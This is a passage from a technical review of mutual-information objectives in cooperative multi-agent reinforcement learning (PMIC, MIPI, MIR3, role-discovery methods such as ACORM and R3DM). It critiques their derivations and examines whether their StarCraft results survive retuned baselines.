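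The tiger scored highest by PMIC's measure, but that isn't independent evidence, because PMIC fits its measure to the team's best episodes. The comparison also required a change to VM3-AC, which caught no animals in its published form. Li and colleagues traced the failure to double Q-learning, which counters overestimated values but can underestimate them instead, and removed it for this test. Adding double Q-learning to plain MADDPG made that method worse too, so underestimating values can be enough to make a method fail in this game, even without an information reward.

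### Information between the state and the joint action

PMIC measures how much the global state $s$ reveals about the team's joint action $\mathbf{u}$. For any agent $i$, with $\mathbf{u}_{-i}$ for everyone else's actions,

$$I(s;\mathbf{u}) = H(\mathbf{u}) - H(u_i \mid s) - H(\mathbf{u}_{-i} \mid u_i, s).$$

Li and colleagues interpret each of the three terms. Raising $H(\mathbf{u})$ makes the team try more joint actions. Lowering $H(u_i \mid s)$ makes agent $i$ more decisive in each state. Lowering $H(\mathbf{u}_{-i} \mid u_i, s)$ makes its teammates' actions more predictable from the state and its own action, and Li and colleagues regard this predictability as the measure of correlation.

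The last interpretation is doubtful for a team with fixed policies. In the paper's model, the agents act independently once the state is known, so the third term is just the teammates' own randomness. Real correlation can appear only across episodes from many different policies, such as those in a replay buffer, where both agents go for the deer in some episodes and for the cat in others.

The measure also doesn't distinguish good behavior from bad. If a light shows two agents which of two rooms holds food, the information between state and action is 1 bit whether the team always goes to the right room or always goes to the wrong one.

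PMIC needs less computation than methods that estimate mutual information for every pair of agents, because it makes one estimate for the whole team. On a simulated robot with six agents, 1,000 steps of training took 31 seconds with PMIC, 24 with plain MADDPG and 183 with VM3-AC. Unlike SIC and MAVEN, PMIC also needs no shared variable at run time.

### Sorting episodes by their results

PMIC decides which behaviour to encourage by sorting episodes into two buffers.

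1. After each episode, it compares the return with the recent average and with the lowest return in the positive buffer. An episode that beats both goes into the positive buffer, where it replaces the worst one if the buffer is full.
2. Every other episode goes into the negative buffer, which discards its oldest contents first.
3. An estimator that Li and colleagues call MINE trains on the positive buffer, and CLUB trains on the negative one.
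4. At each step the team receives
$$r_t + \alpha\, I_{\text{MINE}}(s_t;\mathbf{u}_t) - \beta\, I_{\text{CLUB}}(s_t;\mathbf{u}_t).$$

In the rescue game, a team that usually catches the cat has an average return near 5. If it happens to catch the deer, that episode enters the positive buffer, while new cat episodes enter the negative one. Once the team routinely catches the deer, its average return rises to near 7 and new deer episodes count as inferior, so PMIC starts to push the team away from them.

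At that point the positive buffer still holds old deer episodes, so the two terms have opposite effects on the same behaviour, and their weights determine which dominates. Li and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.001$ and $\beta = 0.1$ for this game, which favours the penalty. If the team never finds the tiger, the positive buffer contains no better episodes, and only the penalty can help.

### What the two estimators compute

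The estimator called MINE uses the softplus objective that Hjelm and colleagues used, not the estimator that Belghazi and colleagues introduced under that name. This objective is negative for any critic, so it is only trivially a lower bound on mutual information.

Dorent, Golland and Wells (2025), in *Connecting Jensen–Shannon and Kullback-Leibler Divergences*, later gave a better reason to use the softplus objective. They proved that the mutual information is at least a certain increasing function of the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which the objective estimates, and that no tighter bound of this kind exists. Raising the objective therefore raises a guaranteed minimum for the mutual information. A score of −1.0, for example, guarantees roughly 0.6 nats.

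That guarantee covers the pairs in the positive buffer, on which the critic trains. PMIC then applies the critic to the current team's actions, which may be quite different. With unlimited data, the best critic gives a state and joint action the score

$$\log \frac{p^+(\mathbf{u} \mid s)}{p^+(\mathbf{u})},$$

where $p^+$ is the frequency in the positive buffer. The score is high if good episodes used this joint action in this state more often than they used it overall. So the reward measures how closely the team's current play resembles its best past play, and not how much information its current policy carries.

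An experiment by Li and colleagues supports this reading. They trained the critic on episodes in which both agents caught the tiger, then used it to guide a new MADDPG team from the start. That team soon learned to catch the tiger, while a team guided by a critic trained on episodes of catching the cat learned to catch the cat.

CLUB has the opposite role. Its network learns to predict the joint action from the state in inferior episodes, and PMIC penalises actions that fit this prediction better than a random action from the buffer does. If an action is far from the prediction, the penalty becomes a bonus, which encourages the team to try something new. In a test on a team stuck with a lower-value animal, switching on the CLUB penalty after 2 million steps raised the team's reward. Cheng and colleagues gave a condition under which the learned version of CLUB is an upper bound, but that condition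 may no longer hold once the policy differs from the data in the buffer.

### A relative of self-imitation

If PMIC mainly rewards resemblance to good episodes, its closest relative is self-imitation, where an agent learns to repeat its own successes. *Generative Adversarial Self-Imitation Learning* (GASIL; Guo, Oh and colleagues, 2018) proposed a single-agent version. It keeps the episodes with the highest returns and trains a discriminator to separate them from the agent's current behaviour. The agent earns more reward the harder its behaviour is to distinguish from those episodes.

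GASIL trains the agent to visit the same states as in good episodes and take the same actions there. PMIC's critic compares state-action pairs from good episodes with shuffled pairs from the same buffer, so it scores only how well an action matches the state it was taken in. PMIC also learns from bad episodes, which GASIL discards.

Self-imitation can help an agent move past a poor early strategy. In a two-dimensional task with green objects near penalised distractors, the standard method PPO soon settled on collecting just one green object. PPO with the self-imitation method GASIL learned more slowly at first but ended up collecting two. In a direct comparison, Li and colleagues found PMIC more effective than GASIL. They suggest that GASIL does worse because it ignores inferior episodes and its discriminator is hard to train.

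Guo and colleagues also point out that most methods that learn from past successes are guaranteed to improve only in a deterministic environment. In a random one, a bad decision sometimes leads to a high return, and the agent then learns to repeat it. PMIC also sorts by return, so it should have the same weakness. A lucky episode with a very high return can stay in the positive buffer for a long time, because only episodes with higher returns replace it.

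### Results and ablations

Li and colleagues added PMIC to several existing methods and tested it on three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Tasks and seeds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Particle environments | Wildlife Rescue, Cooperative Navigation, and Predator Prey with 3, 6, 12 and 24 predators; 10 seeds | PMIC with MADDPG had the highest return on all six |
| Multi-Agent MuJoCo | Two tasks in which each agent sees only its own joints; 10 seeds | PMIC with MADDPG beat five other methods, with a statistically significant difference |
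| SMAC | Six maps; 5 seeds | PMIC with RODE learned faster and won more often than RODE alone |

With 24 predators, only PMIC and VM3-AC learned to cooperate, and VM3-AC took three times as long. The StarCraft evidence is narrower because the main comparison has RODE as its only baseline and only one of its six maps, `MMM2`, is super hard. Adding PMIC also improved MASAC, and it improved QMIX on three StarCraft maps. None of these tests includes EOI or CDS, so they don't show whether sorting episodes helps more than making agents distinct.

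The ablations support the two-sided design:

- **One direction only.** Maximising alone and minimising alone both learned more slowly and reached lower returns than doing both. In tasks with sparse rewards, maximising alone did worse than plain MADDPG, which is the failure that motivated PMIC.
- **One ordinary buffer.** Performance fell when the estimators trained on unsorted episodes. An estimator trained that way gave good and bad episodes about the same value.
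- **Other information measures.** Li and colleagues kept the buffers but replaced $I(s;\mathbf{u})$ with the measures from EITI, SIC and VM3-AC. All three did worse.
- **Another estimator.** Replacing the MINE-type network with a more conventional estimator made little difference.

The last result suggests that the gain comes from sorting the episodes, not from any particular bound. But performance dropped when the buffers were too large, because they kept outdated successes, or too small, because they represented good play poorly.

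PMIC also needs separate tuning for each task. The best weights for a simulated running robot with two agents were $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.0001$, in contrast to the rescue game. Li and colleagues suggest a large $\beta$ for tasks with several competing agreements and a large $\alpha$ for tasks where small improvements lead steadily to the best one. This advice is sensible but requires knowing in advance which kind of task it is. They acknowledge that the method is sensitive to these weights, call their sorting rule simple, and offer no theory of whether the method converges or finds the best policy.

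### Reducing information so that a team can change size

Information can also be harmful after training, if agents have learned to depend on details that later change. Wang, Ye and Lu (2023), in *Mutual-Information Regularized Multi-Agent Policy Iteration*, consider teams that gain or lose members, such as warehouse robots that break down or that a company adds to its fleet. Their method, MIPI, divides what an agent knows into information about itself, $s_i^+$, and information about everything else that varies with the team, $s_i^-$. It then penalises

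$$I(u_i; s_i^- \mid s_i^+),$$

the amount that the rest of the team reveals about an agent's action when the agent's own situation is known. At each step the team's reward falls by

$$\alpha \sum_i \log \frac{\pi_i(u_i \mid s_i^+, s_i^-)}{\pi_i(u_i \mid s_i^+)}.$$

The denominator is a default policy, which is what the agent would do on average without seeing the others. Suppose the default is to attack half the time. An agent that attacks 90% of the time because of what it sees its teammates doing incurs an average penalty of $0.53\alpha$, with information in bits. It should react to them only if doing so increases its reward by more than that.

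The true default is an average over all the teams an agent might meet, and it shifts as the policies change. MIPI approximates it with another network, trained on imaginary teams formed by randomly splitting the units in a real battle into subgroups. Because only the denominator is approximate, the penalty is an upper bound on the true information, which suits a method that reduces that information. Wang and colleagues prove that training converges to the best policy when the default is fixed and the state is fully observed, but they acknowledge that the proof does not hold with the approximation.

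A two-agent game illustrates the idea. Each agent has type A or B, and the agents train as the pairs (A,B) and (B,A) and are tested on the unseen pair (B,B). One joint action earns 8 in every pairing, while the best joint action earns 10 but differs between pairings. Agents trained with the information penalty learned behaviour that carried over to the new pair, unlike agents trained on reward alone or with an entropy bonus. During training, however, an agent's own type already revealed its teammate's, so the true information was zero for any policy that depends only on types, and the penalty must have worked through the imaginary teams.

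In StarCraft, the agents trained in teams of three to five and then fought, without further training, in teams of six to eight. The table gives average win rates over five seeds. REFIL is an earlier method for teams of varying size. The last column shows MIPI with only the information penalty removed.

| Scenario | Team size | MIPI | REFIL | MIPI without the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SZ (two unit types) | 3–5 (training) | 66% | 67% | 62% |
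| | 8 | 28% | 24% | 15% |
| CSZ (three unit types) | 3–5 (training) | 55% | 57% | 54% |
| | 8 | 26% | 16% | 17% |
| MMM (three unit types) | 3–5 (training) | 55% | 61% | 55% |
| | 8 | 47% | 22% | 32% |

MIPI did slightly worse than REFIL on the team sizes it trained on and better on larger ones. Only the gap in MMM is clearly larger than the variation between seeds, and win rates still fell by more than half in the other two scenarios. The last column is a cleaner comparison because it changes only one thing, and it suggests that the penalty itself helps agents cope with larger teams.

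### Reducing information so that a teammate can fail

A teammate might also malfunction or fall under an attacker's control. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization*, address this with MIR3, which trains only on normal episodes. The usual approach trains a team against simulated attackers, but the number of possible sets of compromised agents grows exponentially with the team. MIR3 instead changes the reward to

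$$r_t - \lambda I(h_t; \mathbf{a}_t),$$

where $h_t$ is the agents' histories and $\mathbf{a}_t$ their joint action. The idea is that an agent that reacts less to what it has seen will react less to a misbehaving teammate.

Li and colleagues derive this as a lower bound on an objective that combines normal performance with performance under the worst attack. The proof assumes that attacked episodes cover all histories uniformly, an assumption they acknowledge real attacks may not meet. It also drops the reward the team earns under attack, which is valid only if rewards are never negative. The bound is therefore a poor guide to how much an attacked team will earn.

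The estimate also has a problem. MIR3's pseudocode applies CLUB to each agent's own history and action and adds up the results. For agents that act separately, this sum is conservative because it is never less than the team's total information. To save computation, however, Li and colleagues replace the histories with the global state and argue that the result is still an upper bound because the state contains more information.

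Agents choose their actions from their histories, so the state can influence those actions only through the histories, and $I(s;\mathbf{a}) \leq I(h;\mathbf{a})$. A penalty on $I(s;\mathbf{a})$ can therefore miss some of the dependence between histories and actions. For example, an agent may still be reacting to a teammate's move from ten steps ago that has left no trace in the current state.

The substitute is the same quantity that PMIC raises for its best episodes, but MIR3 lowers it for all episodes. The experiments suggest that lowering it a little is useful. Li and colleagues tested six StarCraft tasks, giving the team extra units because losing control of one had made the maps unwinnable. After training, they froze the team's policies and trained an attacker to do as much harm as possible by controlling one agent. With both MADDPG and QMIX as the base, MIR3 held up better under attack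 than methods that had trained against attackers, and it performed as well as they did when there was no attack. It added 3% to 55% to the base method's training time, depending on the task.

The weight $\lambda$ has a narrow useful range. In a battle of four units against three, robustness and ordinary performance both improved slightly up to $\lambda = 5 \times 10^{-4}$, then collapsed, because agents can't coordinate if they can't respond to what they see. MIR3 also worked outside simulation, in a test where ten small wheeled robots had to gather in a 2 × 2 m arena while one of them followed an attacker's policy. It earned 14% more reward than the best alternative, averaged over ten runs.

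MIR3 limits how much an agent's actions depend on its history, but the same kind of penalty can apply to an internal summary instead. *High-order Interactions Modeling for Interpretable Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (2025) trains a vector $m$ that each agent computes from its history $h$, with the objective

$$I(m; \mathbf{u}^*) - \beta I(m; h),$$

where $\mathbf{u}^*$ is the best joint action. It maximises a lower bound on the first term and minimises an upper bound on the second. The summary keeps what helps to predict the best joint action and discards the rest of the history, so here the penalty doesn't directly discourage agents from responding to their teammates.

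## Contrastive roles and roles that predict the future (2021 to 2026)

In ROMA, each agent infers its own role from only a single observation, and neither of ROMA's losses makes different roles lead to different behaviour. Later role methods mostly changed what an agent infers its role from and what the role is trained to predict.

### Roles as sets of actions

*RODE*, which shares its first author with ROMA, drops the information objective. A role in RODE is a restricted set of actions. A network first learns to represent each action as a vector by predicting the agent's next observation and the team's reward from that vector, the agent's current observation and its teammates' actions. After 50,000 steps, k-means clustering groups actions with similar vectors, and each cluster becomes one role's action set for the rest of training. On `corridor`, the three clusters were attacking, moving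 towards the enemy and moving away. At regular intervals, a shared network picks a role for each agent, which can then use only that role's actions.

With eight seeds, RODE had the highest win rate on 10 of SMAC's 14 maps after 2 million steps, including all nine hard and super hard ones. It usually learned more slowly on the five easy maps. The gain appears to come from the clustering, because in ablations RODE did no better than QMIX when the action sets were random or when every role could use every action. Without further training, a policy trained with six units on `corridor` won half its games on maps with three times as many agents.

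Restricting actions shortens the search, but it doesn't ensure that agents divide the work. All agents share a role selector that picks the highest-valued role for an agent's history, so two agents with the same history choose the same role unless one of them explores.

### Roles as clusters of histories

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), a different group from the one that retuned QMIX's exploration, introduced ACORM in *Attention-Guided Contrastive Role Representations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They objected that RODE's action sets never change during training and that the single observation ROMA uses contains too little information about complex behaviour. ACORM infers a role from the agent's whole history.

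1. A recurrent network, shared by all agents, turns each agent's observations and actions so far into a vector $e_i$ with 128 numbers.
2. At regular intervals, k-means sorts the agents into $K$ clusters according to these vectors. Hu and colleagues set $K = 3$.
3. A role encoder turns $e_i$ into a role representation $z_i$ with 64 numbers, which the agent's utility network takes as an extra input.
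4. A contrastive loss pulls together the representations of agents in the same cluster and pushes apart those of agents in different clusters.

The objective is to maximise $I(z; M)$, the mutual information between an agent's role $M$ and its representation $z$. InfoNCE gives the lower bound $\log K - \mathbb{E}[L_i]$. Writing $C_i$ for the agents in $i$'s cluster, the loss is

$$L_i = -\log \frac{\sum_{j \in C_i} \exp(z_i^\top W z_j)}{\sum_{j \in C_i} \exp(z_i^\top W z_j) + \sum_{j \notin C_i} \exp(z_i^\top W z_j)},$$

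where $W$ is a learned matrix that scores how similar two representations are. As with CIA, InfoNCE's ceiling costs nothing here.

This objective is fairly easy to satisfy. ACORM's roles are just clusters, computed from the same vectors $e_i$ that the encoder receives, so an encoder that copied $e_i$ would keep all the information about the cluster. The loss therefore makes the role signal clearer but does not reward agents for behaving differently. As in ROMA, only Q-learning can do that.

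K-means also returns three clusters whether or not there are three kinds of behaviour. In the four-room maze, it would split four nearly identical histories by some trivial difference, and the loss would push the clusters' representations further apart. That may be useful, because a shared Q-network would otherwise receive nearly the same input for all four agents.

### Letting the state attend to roles

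ACORM's other change is to the mixer. A recurrent network summarises the global states so far in a vector $s$, and an attention mechanism compares this summary with each agent's role representation:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp\big(s W^Q (z_i W^K)^\top / \sqrt{d}\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(s W^Q (z_j W^K)^\top / \sqrt{d}\big)}.$$

Here $W^Q$ and $W^K$ are learned matrices and $d$ is the size of the vectors they produce. The mixer's weights depend on the state and on the $\alpha_i$-weighted sum of the role representations, so the mixer can assign credit according to each agent's role. Four such attention mechanisms run in parallel.

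In tests on 12 SMAC maps with five seeds, ACORM outperformed QMIX, RODE, EOI, CDS, CIA and two other methods on every super hard map and most of the others. Its lead was largest on `MMM2`, `3s5z_vs_3s6z` and `corridor`. All runs decayed $\epsilon$ over only 80,000 steps, and QMIX does better on `6h_vs_8z` with a slower decay, so the baselines may have performed below their best.

Removing either the contrastive loss or the attention lowered the win rate, but both reduced versions still clearly beat QMIX on the super hard maps. The version without the contrastive loss has no information objective, so a good part of ACORM's gain comes from the architecture. The contrastive loss made results more consistent across seeds. Changing the number of clusters $K$ from 2 to 5 made little difference, except on `5m_vs_6m`, where using five clusters for five agents hurt performance slightly.

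On `MMM2`, the Marauders formed one role cluster at the first step and six of the Marines formed another. By step 12, both Marauders had joined five Marines who were firing at the same enemies, and two badly injured Marines had split off. By step 40, one cluster consisted of dead units. The clusters evidently sometimes reflect a division of labour and sometimes only the units' condition.

In Google Research Football, ACORM won more often than QMIX and CDS on three attacking tasks that gave rewards only at the end of the game. Hu and colleagues ran these tests for 2 million steps while replying to reviewers and had no time to test other baselines. The comparison leaves out MAPPO, which beat CDS on the hard counterattack in Yu and colleagues' tests. On six SMAC maps, though, a version of ACORM based on MAPPO improved on plain MAPPO.

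### Adding the future

*R3DM* builds on ACORM and adds a requirement, that an agent's role should shape what it does next. Let $m_t$ be the role at step $t$, $\tau_t$ the agent's history and $\tau_{t+1:t+k}$ its next $k$ steps. The chain rule of mutual information splits what the role reveals about the whole trajectory into a past part and a future part:

$$I(m_t; \tau_{t+k}) = I(m_t; \tau_t) + I(m_t; \tau_{t+1:t+k} \mid \tau_t).$$

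R3DM relates roles to the past with ACORM's clusters and contrastive loss, using a history vector $e$ and a role representation $z$ for each agent. To relate roles to the future, it substitutes $z$ for the role and splits the mutual information into an action part and a next-observation part, as CDS does for agent identity.

Each part becomes an intrinsic reward. The policy reward compares what agent $i$ would do under its own role with its average behaviour under the roles that the $n$ team members currently hold:

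$$r^{\text{pol}} = \mathrm{KL}\Big(\mathrm{SoftMax}\,Q_i(\cdot \mid \tau_i, z_i) \;\Big\|\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_j \mathrm{SoftMax}\,Q_i(\cdot \mid \tau_i, z_j)\Big).$$

The dynamics reward needs two learned models of the observation $o_{t+1}$ that follows the agent's action $a_t$. The model $q$ receives the role and the model $p$ does not:

$$r^{\text{dyn}} = \beta_1 \log q(o_{t+1} \mid \tau_t, a_t, z) - \log p(o_{t+1} \mid \tau_t, a_t).$$

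Both are recurrent world models taken from Dreamer, a family of methods in which an agent learns a simulator of its environment. R3DM adds the two rewards to the task reward with a small weight, 0.05 or 0.1. It predicts only one step ahead ($k = 1$), although Q-learning still carries each step's reward back to earlier decisions.

### What the two rewards measure

R3DM's own version of the first equation differs by conditioning the left-hand side on the history while keeping the past term on the right. Once the history is known, the past adds no information about the role, so the stated lower bound can exceed the quantity it is supposed to bound. The proof assumes that the history determines the vector $e$ and that $e$ alone determines the distribution of $z$. Under those assumptions the role drops out, and the information on the left is exactly zero.

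The future term has the same problem. In R3DM's pseudocode, the role encoder is a deterministic network, so an agent's history fixes its representation $z$. $z$ therefore adds no information beyond the history, and $I(\tau_{t+1:t+k}; z \mid \tau_t) = 0$ for any weights. ROMA's identifiability objective failed in the same way.

The rewards are not zero, however, because they rely on approximations. R3DM presents the dynamics reward as a lower bound, which would be correct if the numerator $q$ were the only learned model. Since $p$ is also learned, its errors push the estimate up while errors in $q$ push it down. With $\beta_1 = 1$ and a true value of zero, the average reward is the error of the model without the role minus the error of the model with it. It is positive wherever the role, as a ready-made summary of the history, makes prediction easier. That could work as a kind of curiosity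 bonus, but it doesn't measure how much a role shapes the future.

Most of the maps also use a different value of $\beta_1$. As in CDS, a value below 1 rewards surprising observations and a value above 1 penalises them. Two of the SMACv2 tasks set it to 0.2, which puts four fifths of the weight on surprise.

The policy reward is more useful than its derivation suggests. It measures how differently the agent would act if it held a teammate's role, which is a counterfactual comparison rather than a measure of information. An agent can earn up to $\log_2 n$ bits at every step but earns nothing if the network ignores the role input, so the reward gives the policy an incentive to use roles that ROMA and ACORM lack. But two agents with identical histories still have identical roles, and if those two are the whole team, as with the firefighting drones in R3DM's example, the reward is zero until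 their observations differ.

### How the gain varies by map

R3DM reports gains of up to 20% in final win rate. It compares its method, over five random seeds, with QMIX, ACORM, CIA, GoMARL (which sorts agents into groups), CDS and EMC (which rewards exploration).

| Tasks | $\beta_1$ | R3DM's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| `3s5z_vs_3s6z` (SMAC) | 1.0 | Higher, and among the gains of up to 20% |
| `corridor`, `6h_vs_8z` (SMAC) | 1.0, 0.9 | Higher, with faster learning |
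| `5m_vs_6m`, `MMM2`, `27m_vs_30m` (SMAC) | 2.0, 2.0, 1.0 | Not among the maps that R3DM singles out for gains |
| Protoss and Terran, 5 against 5 (SMACv2) | 0.5, 1.0 | Level with ACORM |
| Zerg, 5 against 5 (SMACv2) | 0.2 | Higher |
| Protoss, 10 against 11 (SMACv2) | 0.5 | Higher, and among the gains of up to 20% |
| Zerg, 10 against 11 (SMACv2) | 0.2 | Higher |
| Terran, 10 against 11 (SMACv2) | 0.5 | Not among the tasks that R3DM singles out for gains |

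The gains are concentrated on SMAC's hardest maps and some of the randomised SMACv2 tasks. No method made much progress on the 10-against-11 tasks, so even the leading method's teams were weak there.

On `3s5z_vs_3s6z`, R3DM without the contrastive loss still beat ACORM, so the intrinsic rewards account for much of the improvement. Predicting one step ahead worked as well as predicting two, while predicting five or ten did worse, probably because prediction errors accumulate. In one battle on this map, an R3DM Stalker drew three enemy Zealots away while its teammates split into two groups and attacked the rest. ACORM's agents all attacked together and lost. R3DM's models predict each agent's observations from that agent's history alone, and R3DM lists ignoring teammates' actions as a limitation.

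### Roles for unfamiliar teammates

In ACORM and R3DM, an agent's role depends only on its own past. In *CORD*, Matsuyama, Su and colleagues (2025) instead use a controller that assigns roles based on observations from every agent. They want the team to cope with changes in its size and with partners it has never met. They start with a high-entropy distribution of roles, so that the team doesn't specialise too narrowly, and then constrain it using the controller's information about the other agents.

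Let $c$ be an agent's role, $q$ an encoding of its observation and the team's, and $\bar{I}$ an attention-weighted summary of the other agents' observations, last actions and last roles. Then

$$H(c \mid q) = I(c; \bar{I} \mid q) + H(c \mid \bar{I}, q).$$

This identity holds for any three variables. The causal interpretation comes from also assuming that teammates' earlier actions and roles influence an agent's current role, but their simultaneous actions and roles don't. Matsuyama and colleagues call the first term causal influence and the second role heterogeneity, and turn each into a reward.

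CORD maximises an influence reward borrowed from Jaques and colleagues. The reward is the KL divergence between the role distribution given the real summary $\bar{I}$ and the one given a fixed constant vector. Mutual information would replace the second distribution with the average role distribution over all summaries. With the constant, the reward is on average at or above the true mutual information. A controller can therefore raise the reward even if it produces the same role distribution for every real summary, as long as it produces a different one for the constant.

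The heterogeneity reward is the determinant of a matrix with entries $A_{ij} = e^{-d_{ij}}$, where $d_{ij}$ is the KL divergence between two agents' role distributions, summed over both directions. For two agents the determinant is $1 - e^{-2d}$, which is 0 if their role distributions match and 0.86 at $d = 1$. Treating this determinant as entropy is a modelling choice, because two narrow distributions far apart have low entropy but still score almost 1. The determinant is also zero if any two agents match, so a team of four with two roles scores no better than a team of four with one, whereas ROMA's specialisation loss tends to favour agents sharing roles.

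The experiments trained teams of two to four agents to collect resources while defending a home from invaders, and then tested them in larger teams. CORD controlled every agent in some tests and only part of the team in others, with built-in agents it had not trained with making up the rest. The table gives average episode rewards over five seeds.

| Version | Training tasks | Six agents, all CORD's own | Six agents, some unfamiliar |
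|---|---|---|---|
| Roles drawn at random | 69 | 140 | 133 |
| Learned roles, no intrinsic rewards | 115 | 202 | 113 |
| Full CORD | 139 | 211 | 166 |

CORD's intrinsic rewards improved performance by 47% when some teammates were unfamiliar. When CORD controlled the whole larger team, they improved it by 4%, which is within the variation between seeds. Random roles beat learned ones with unfamiliar teammates, although they did far worse in training. A controller trained on task reward alone seems to learn to rely on how its own agents respond.

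CORD also had the best result on 8 of 12 StarCraft generalisation tests. In the eight-unit MMM battle it won 71% of games, compared with 62% for the next best method and 6% for ROMA. But ROMA's agents act on their own observations, while CORD's controller needs every agent's observations at run time, as Matsuyama and colleagues acknowledge. COPA is a fairer comparison because a coach with a global view periodically advises its agents. In the six-agent task with unfamiliar teammates, CORD scored 166 and COPA scored 150.

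### Dependencies, divided inputs and language agents

In *GRDC* (2026), Gao, Liang and colleagues challenged the idea that similar behaviour indicates a shared role. Two Zealots in separate skirmishes may fight the same way without working together. They argued that agents behave alike because they cooperate, and that grouping agents by behaviour reverses cause and effect.

GRDC builds roles from the agents' links to each other. Each agent weighs the histories of teammates within sight range, combines the result with its own history, and picks the closest of $K$ learned role vectors. It then exchanges messages only with agents in the same role. Extra loss terms spread the agents over the roles and keep the role vectors different, and training deletes roles that few agents use. Spreading agents over roles raises the role's entropy, which is only one of the two terms in its mutual information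 with the agent's situation, and choosing roles at random would raise it too.

GRDC had the highest win rate on eight of nine SMACv2 tasks, tested with four seeds. With ten Protoss units on each side, it won 60% of games, compared with 48% for the best communication baseline and 4% for RODE. The only role-based baselines were RODE and one other method, so GRDC has not been compared with ACORM or R3DM. In a predator-prey game, removing the links between agents made GRDC perform worse than plain MAPPO, while removing only the messages reduced its reward by 29%.

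So the links seem to matter, but they depend on who can see whom, which is only a rough proxy for who needs whom. Gao and colleagues support their causal argument by showing that agents with the same role choose the same targets. Agents that exchange messages would probably choose the same targets anyway, and grouping agents by similarity would produce the same result. Unlike ROMA and ACORM, GRDC also needs communication at run time.

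*Towards Complete Multi-Agent Coordination Policy Learning via Denoising Maximum Entropy Optimization* (2026) introduces Dspic, a method in which all agents share one network. The paper argues that earlier compromises between shared and separate policies, which cluster agents or mask parts of the network, depend on prior knowledge of the environment and struggle when a team has several good ways to act. Dspic learns a role embedding for each agent by self-supervision and uses it to project the agent's observations, under orthogonality constraints, so that different agents' inputs hardly overlap. The shared network can then treat the same observation differently for each agent. This produces a more complicated mix of behaviour, which Dspic represents with a diffusion policy that generates each action by gradually removing noise.

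The method comes with a guarantee that sharing parameters loses nothing if the division is complete. In principle, agent indices allow the same range of policies, so any practical advantage of separated inputs would have to come from making the different policies easier to learn, by reducing the gradient conflicts that remain with indices. Separating the inputs may also reduce the benefit of sharing, because agents whose inputs never overlap have less to learn from each other's experience. In tests on Multi-Agent MuJoCo, SMAC, SMACv2 and a foraging game, Dspic needed less experience than competing methods.

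*ExRole* (2026) applies role discovery to teams of language models. It argues that ROMA, RODE, ACORM and R3DM assume compact states and actions, whereas a language agent's role also has to organise messages, retrieved evidence and answers that arrive late. ExRole extracts recurring functions from a team's earlier trajectories and gives each one a fixed identity, which determines the agent's instructions, its share of the credit and which small set of add-on weights it trains.

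## Do the reported gains survive retesting?

Most of the gains described so far come from experiments that each method's inventors ran, usually with five seeds and with rival methods at their default settings. Other groups have since rerun some of these comparisons and examined the tasks.

### How far tuning alone takes QMIX

Hu and colleagues found that much of the advantage of QMIX variants came from implementation differences between the codebases. They listed these differences and tuned QMIX on each StarCraft map, with five runs per experiment. The search covered the optimiser (Adam or RMSProp), the learning rate, the batch size, the number of past episodes kept for training, the width of the networks and the length of the $\epsilon$ decay. It also covered $Q(\lambda)$, a learning target that blends one-step estimates of future reward with longer ones.

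With the best settings for each map, QMIX's median win rate rose from 0% to 100% on `corridor`, from 0% to 93% on `6h_vs_8z`, from 3% to 93% on `3s5z_vs_3s6z` and from 56% to 100% on `27m_vs_30m`. These figures slightly overstate QMIX's performance, because the settings were chosen and scored on the same maps.

Hu and colleagues ran a fairer test by giving every method the same kind of search. They used two maps, `5m_vs_6m` and `3s5z_vs_3s6z`, to choose one general setting per method from a list of values that allows up to 576 combinations. They then trained each method for 10 million steps on nine hard and super hard maps. QMIX had an average win rate of 94%, Qatten (which adds attention to the mixer) 93%, QPLEX 92%, and VDN and Weighted QMIX 90% each. Another method beat QMIX on only one map, `6h_vs_8z`, where VDN won 87% and QMIX 84%. Gaps this small mean little with five runs, but QMIX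 clearly wasn't behind the other methods.

The variants relax QMIX's monotonicity restriction, which also motivated MAVEN. Hu and colleagues argue that the restriction does little harm in StarCraft, because the reward for damage, kills and victory divides naturally among the agents. Two actor-critic methods that don't need the restriction learned more slowly when Hu and colleagues removed it. They also found that QMIX can sometimes solve a nonmonotonic game if the designer changes its rewards. For example, QMIX fails in a game where the reward is 12 if both agents pick the first action and −12 if only one does, but it finds the best joint action when the −12 is changed to −0.5.

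Hu and colleagues did not retest MAVEN, ROMA or CDS, so their results are only indirect evidence about those methods. A rough comparison is possible for CIA, which makes the mixer's credits reveal agent identity. The table shows CIA's win rates, in percent, beside those from Hu and colleagues' experiments.

| Map | QMIX, before tuning | QMIX, in CIA's experiments | QMIX with CIA | QMIX, general tuned setting | QPLEX, general tuned setting |
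|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `corridor` | 0 | 58 | 80 | 100 | 96 |
| `6h_vs_8z` | 0 | 36 | 49 | 84 | 78 |
| `3s5z_vs_3s6z` | 3 | 38 | 87 | 75 | 68 |

Tuned QMIX with no information term did better than QMIX with CIA on two of the three maps, although the two groups trained differently and one reported medians while the other reported means. The two groups' untuned versions of QMIX also differ by 35 to 58 points, as much as most of the gains from information terms.

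The comparison of CDS with QPLEX has the same problem, because it used QPLEX with the settings in its original code. An information term might still help a tuned method, but on `corridor` it could only make learning faster, since tuned QMIX already wins every game.

### MAVEN in other groups' hands

Other groups have rerun MAVEN more often than any other method. When Wang and colleagues tested ROMA on nine maps with five seeds, MAVEN did worse than QMIX on most of them. Leroy and colleagues, who introduced QVMix, ran MAVEN and QMIX ten times on each of eight maps, using the settings that each method's inventors recommend. Only one of those maps, `2s3z`, was also in ROMA's tests. The table gives the average win rates at the end of training, in percent.

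| Map | QMIX | MAVEN |
|---|---|---|
| `3m` | 100 | 98.7 |
| `8m` | 96.6 | 98.3 |
| `so_many_baneling` | 100 | 97.0 |
| `2m_vs_1z` | 100 | 100 |
| `MMM` | 100 | 97.0 |
| `2s3z` | 96.6 | 97.5 |
| `3s5z` | 40.0 | 40.8 |
| `3s_vs_3z` | 100 | 97.9 |

MAVEN and QMIX are level, with no gap above 3 points, while a single game in one run's 24-game test is worth about 4. Only `3s5z` left much room for improvement, and MAVEN's exploration did not help there. QVMix, which also trains a network to estimate the value of each state, reached 86.6% on that map. Leroy and colleagues found that QVMix overestimated future reward less than QMIX and MAVEN did, so value estimation, not exploration, probably limited scores on `3s5z`.

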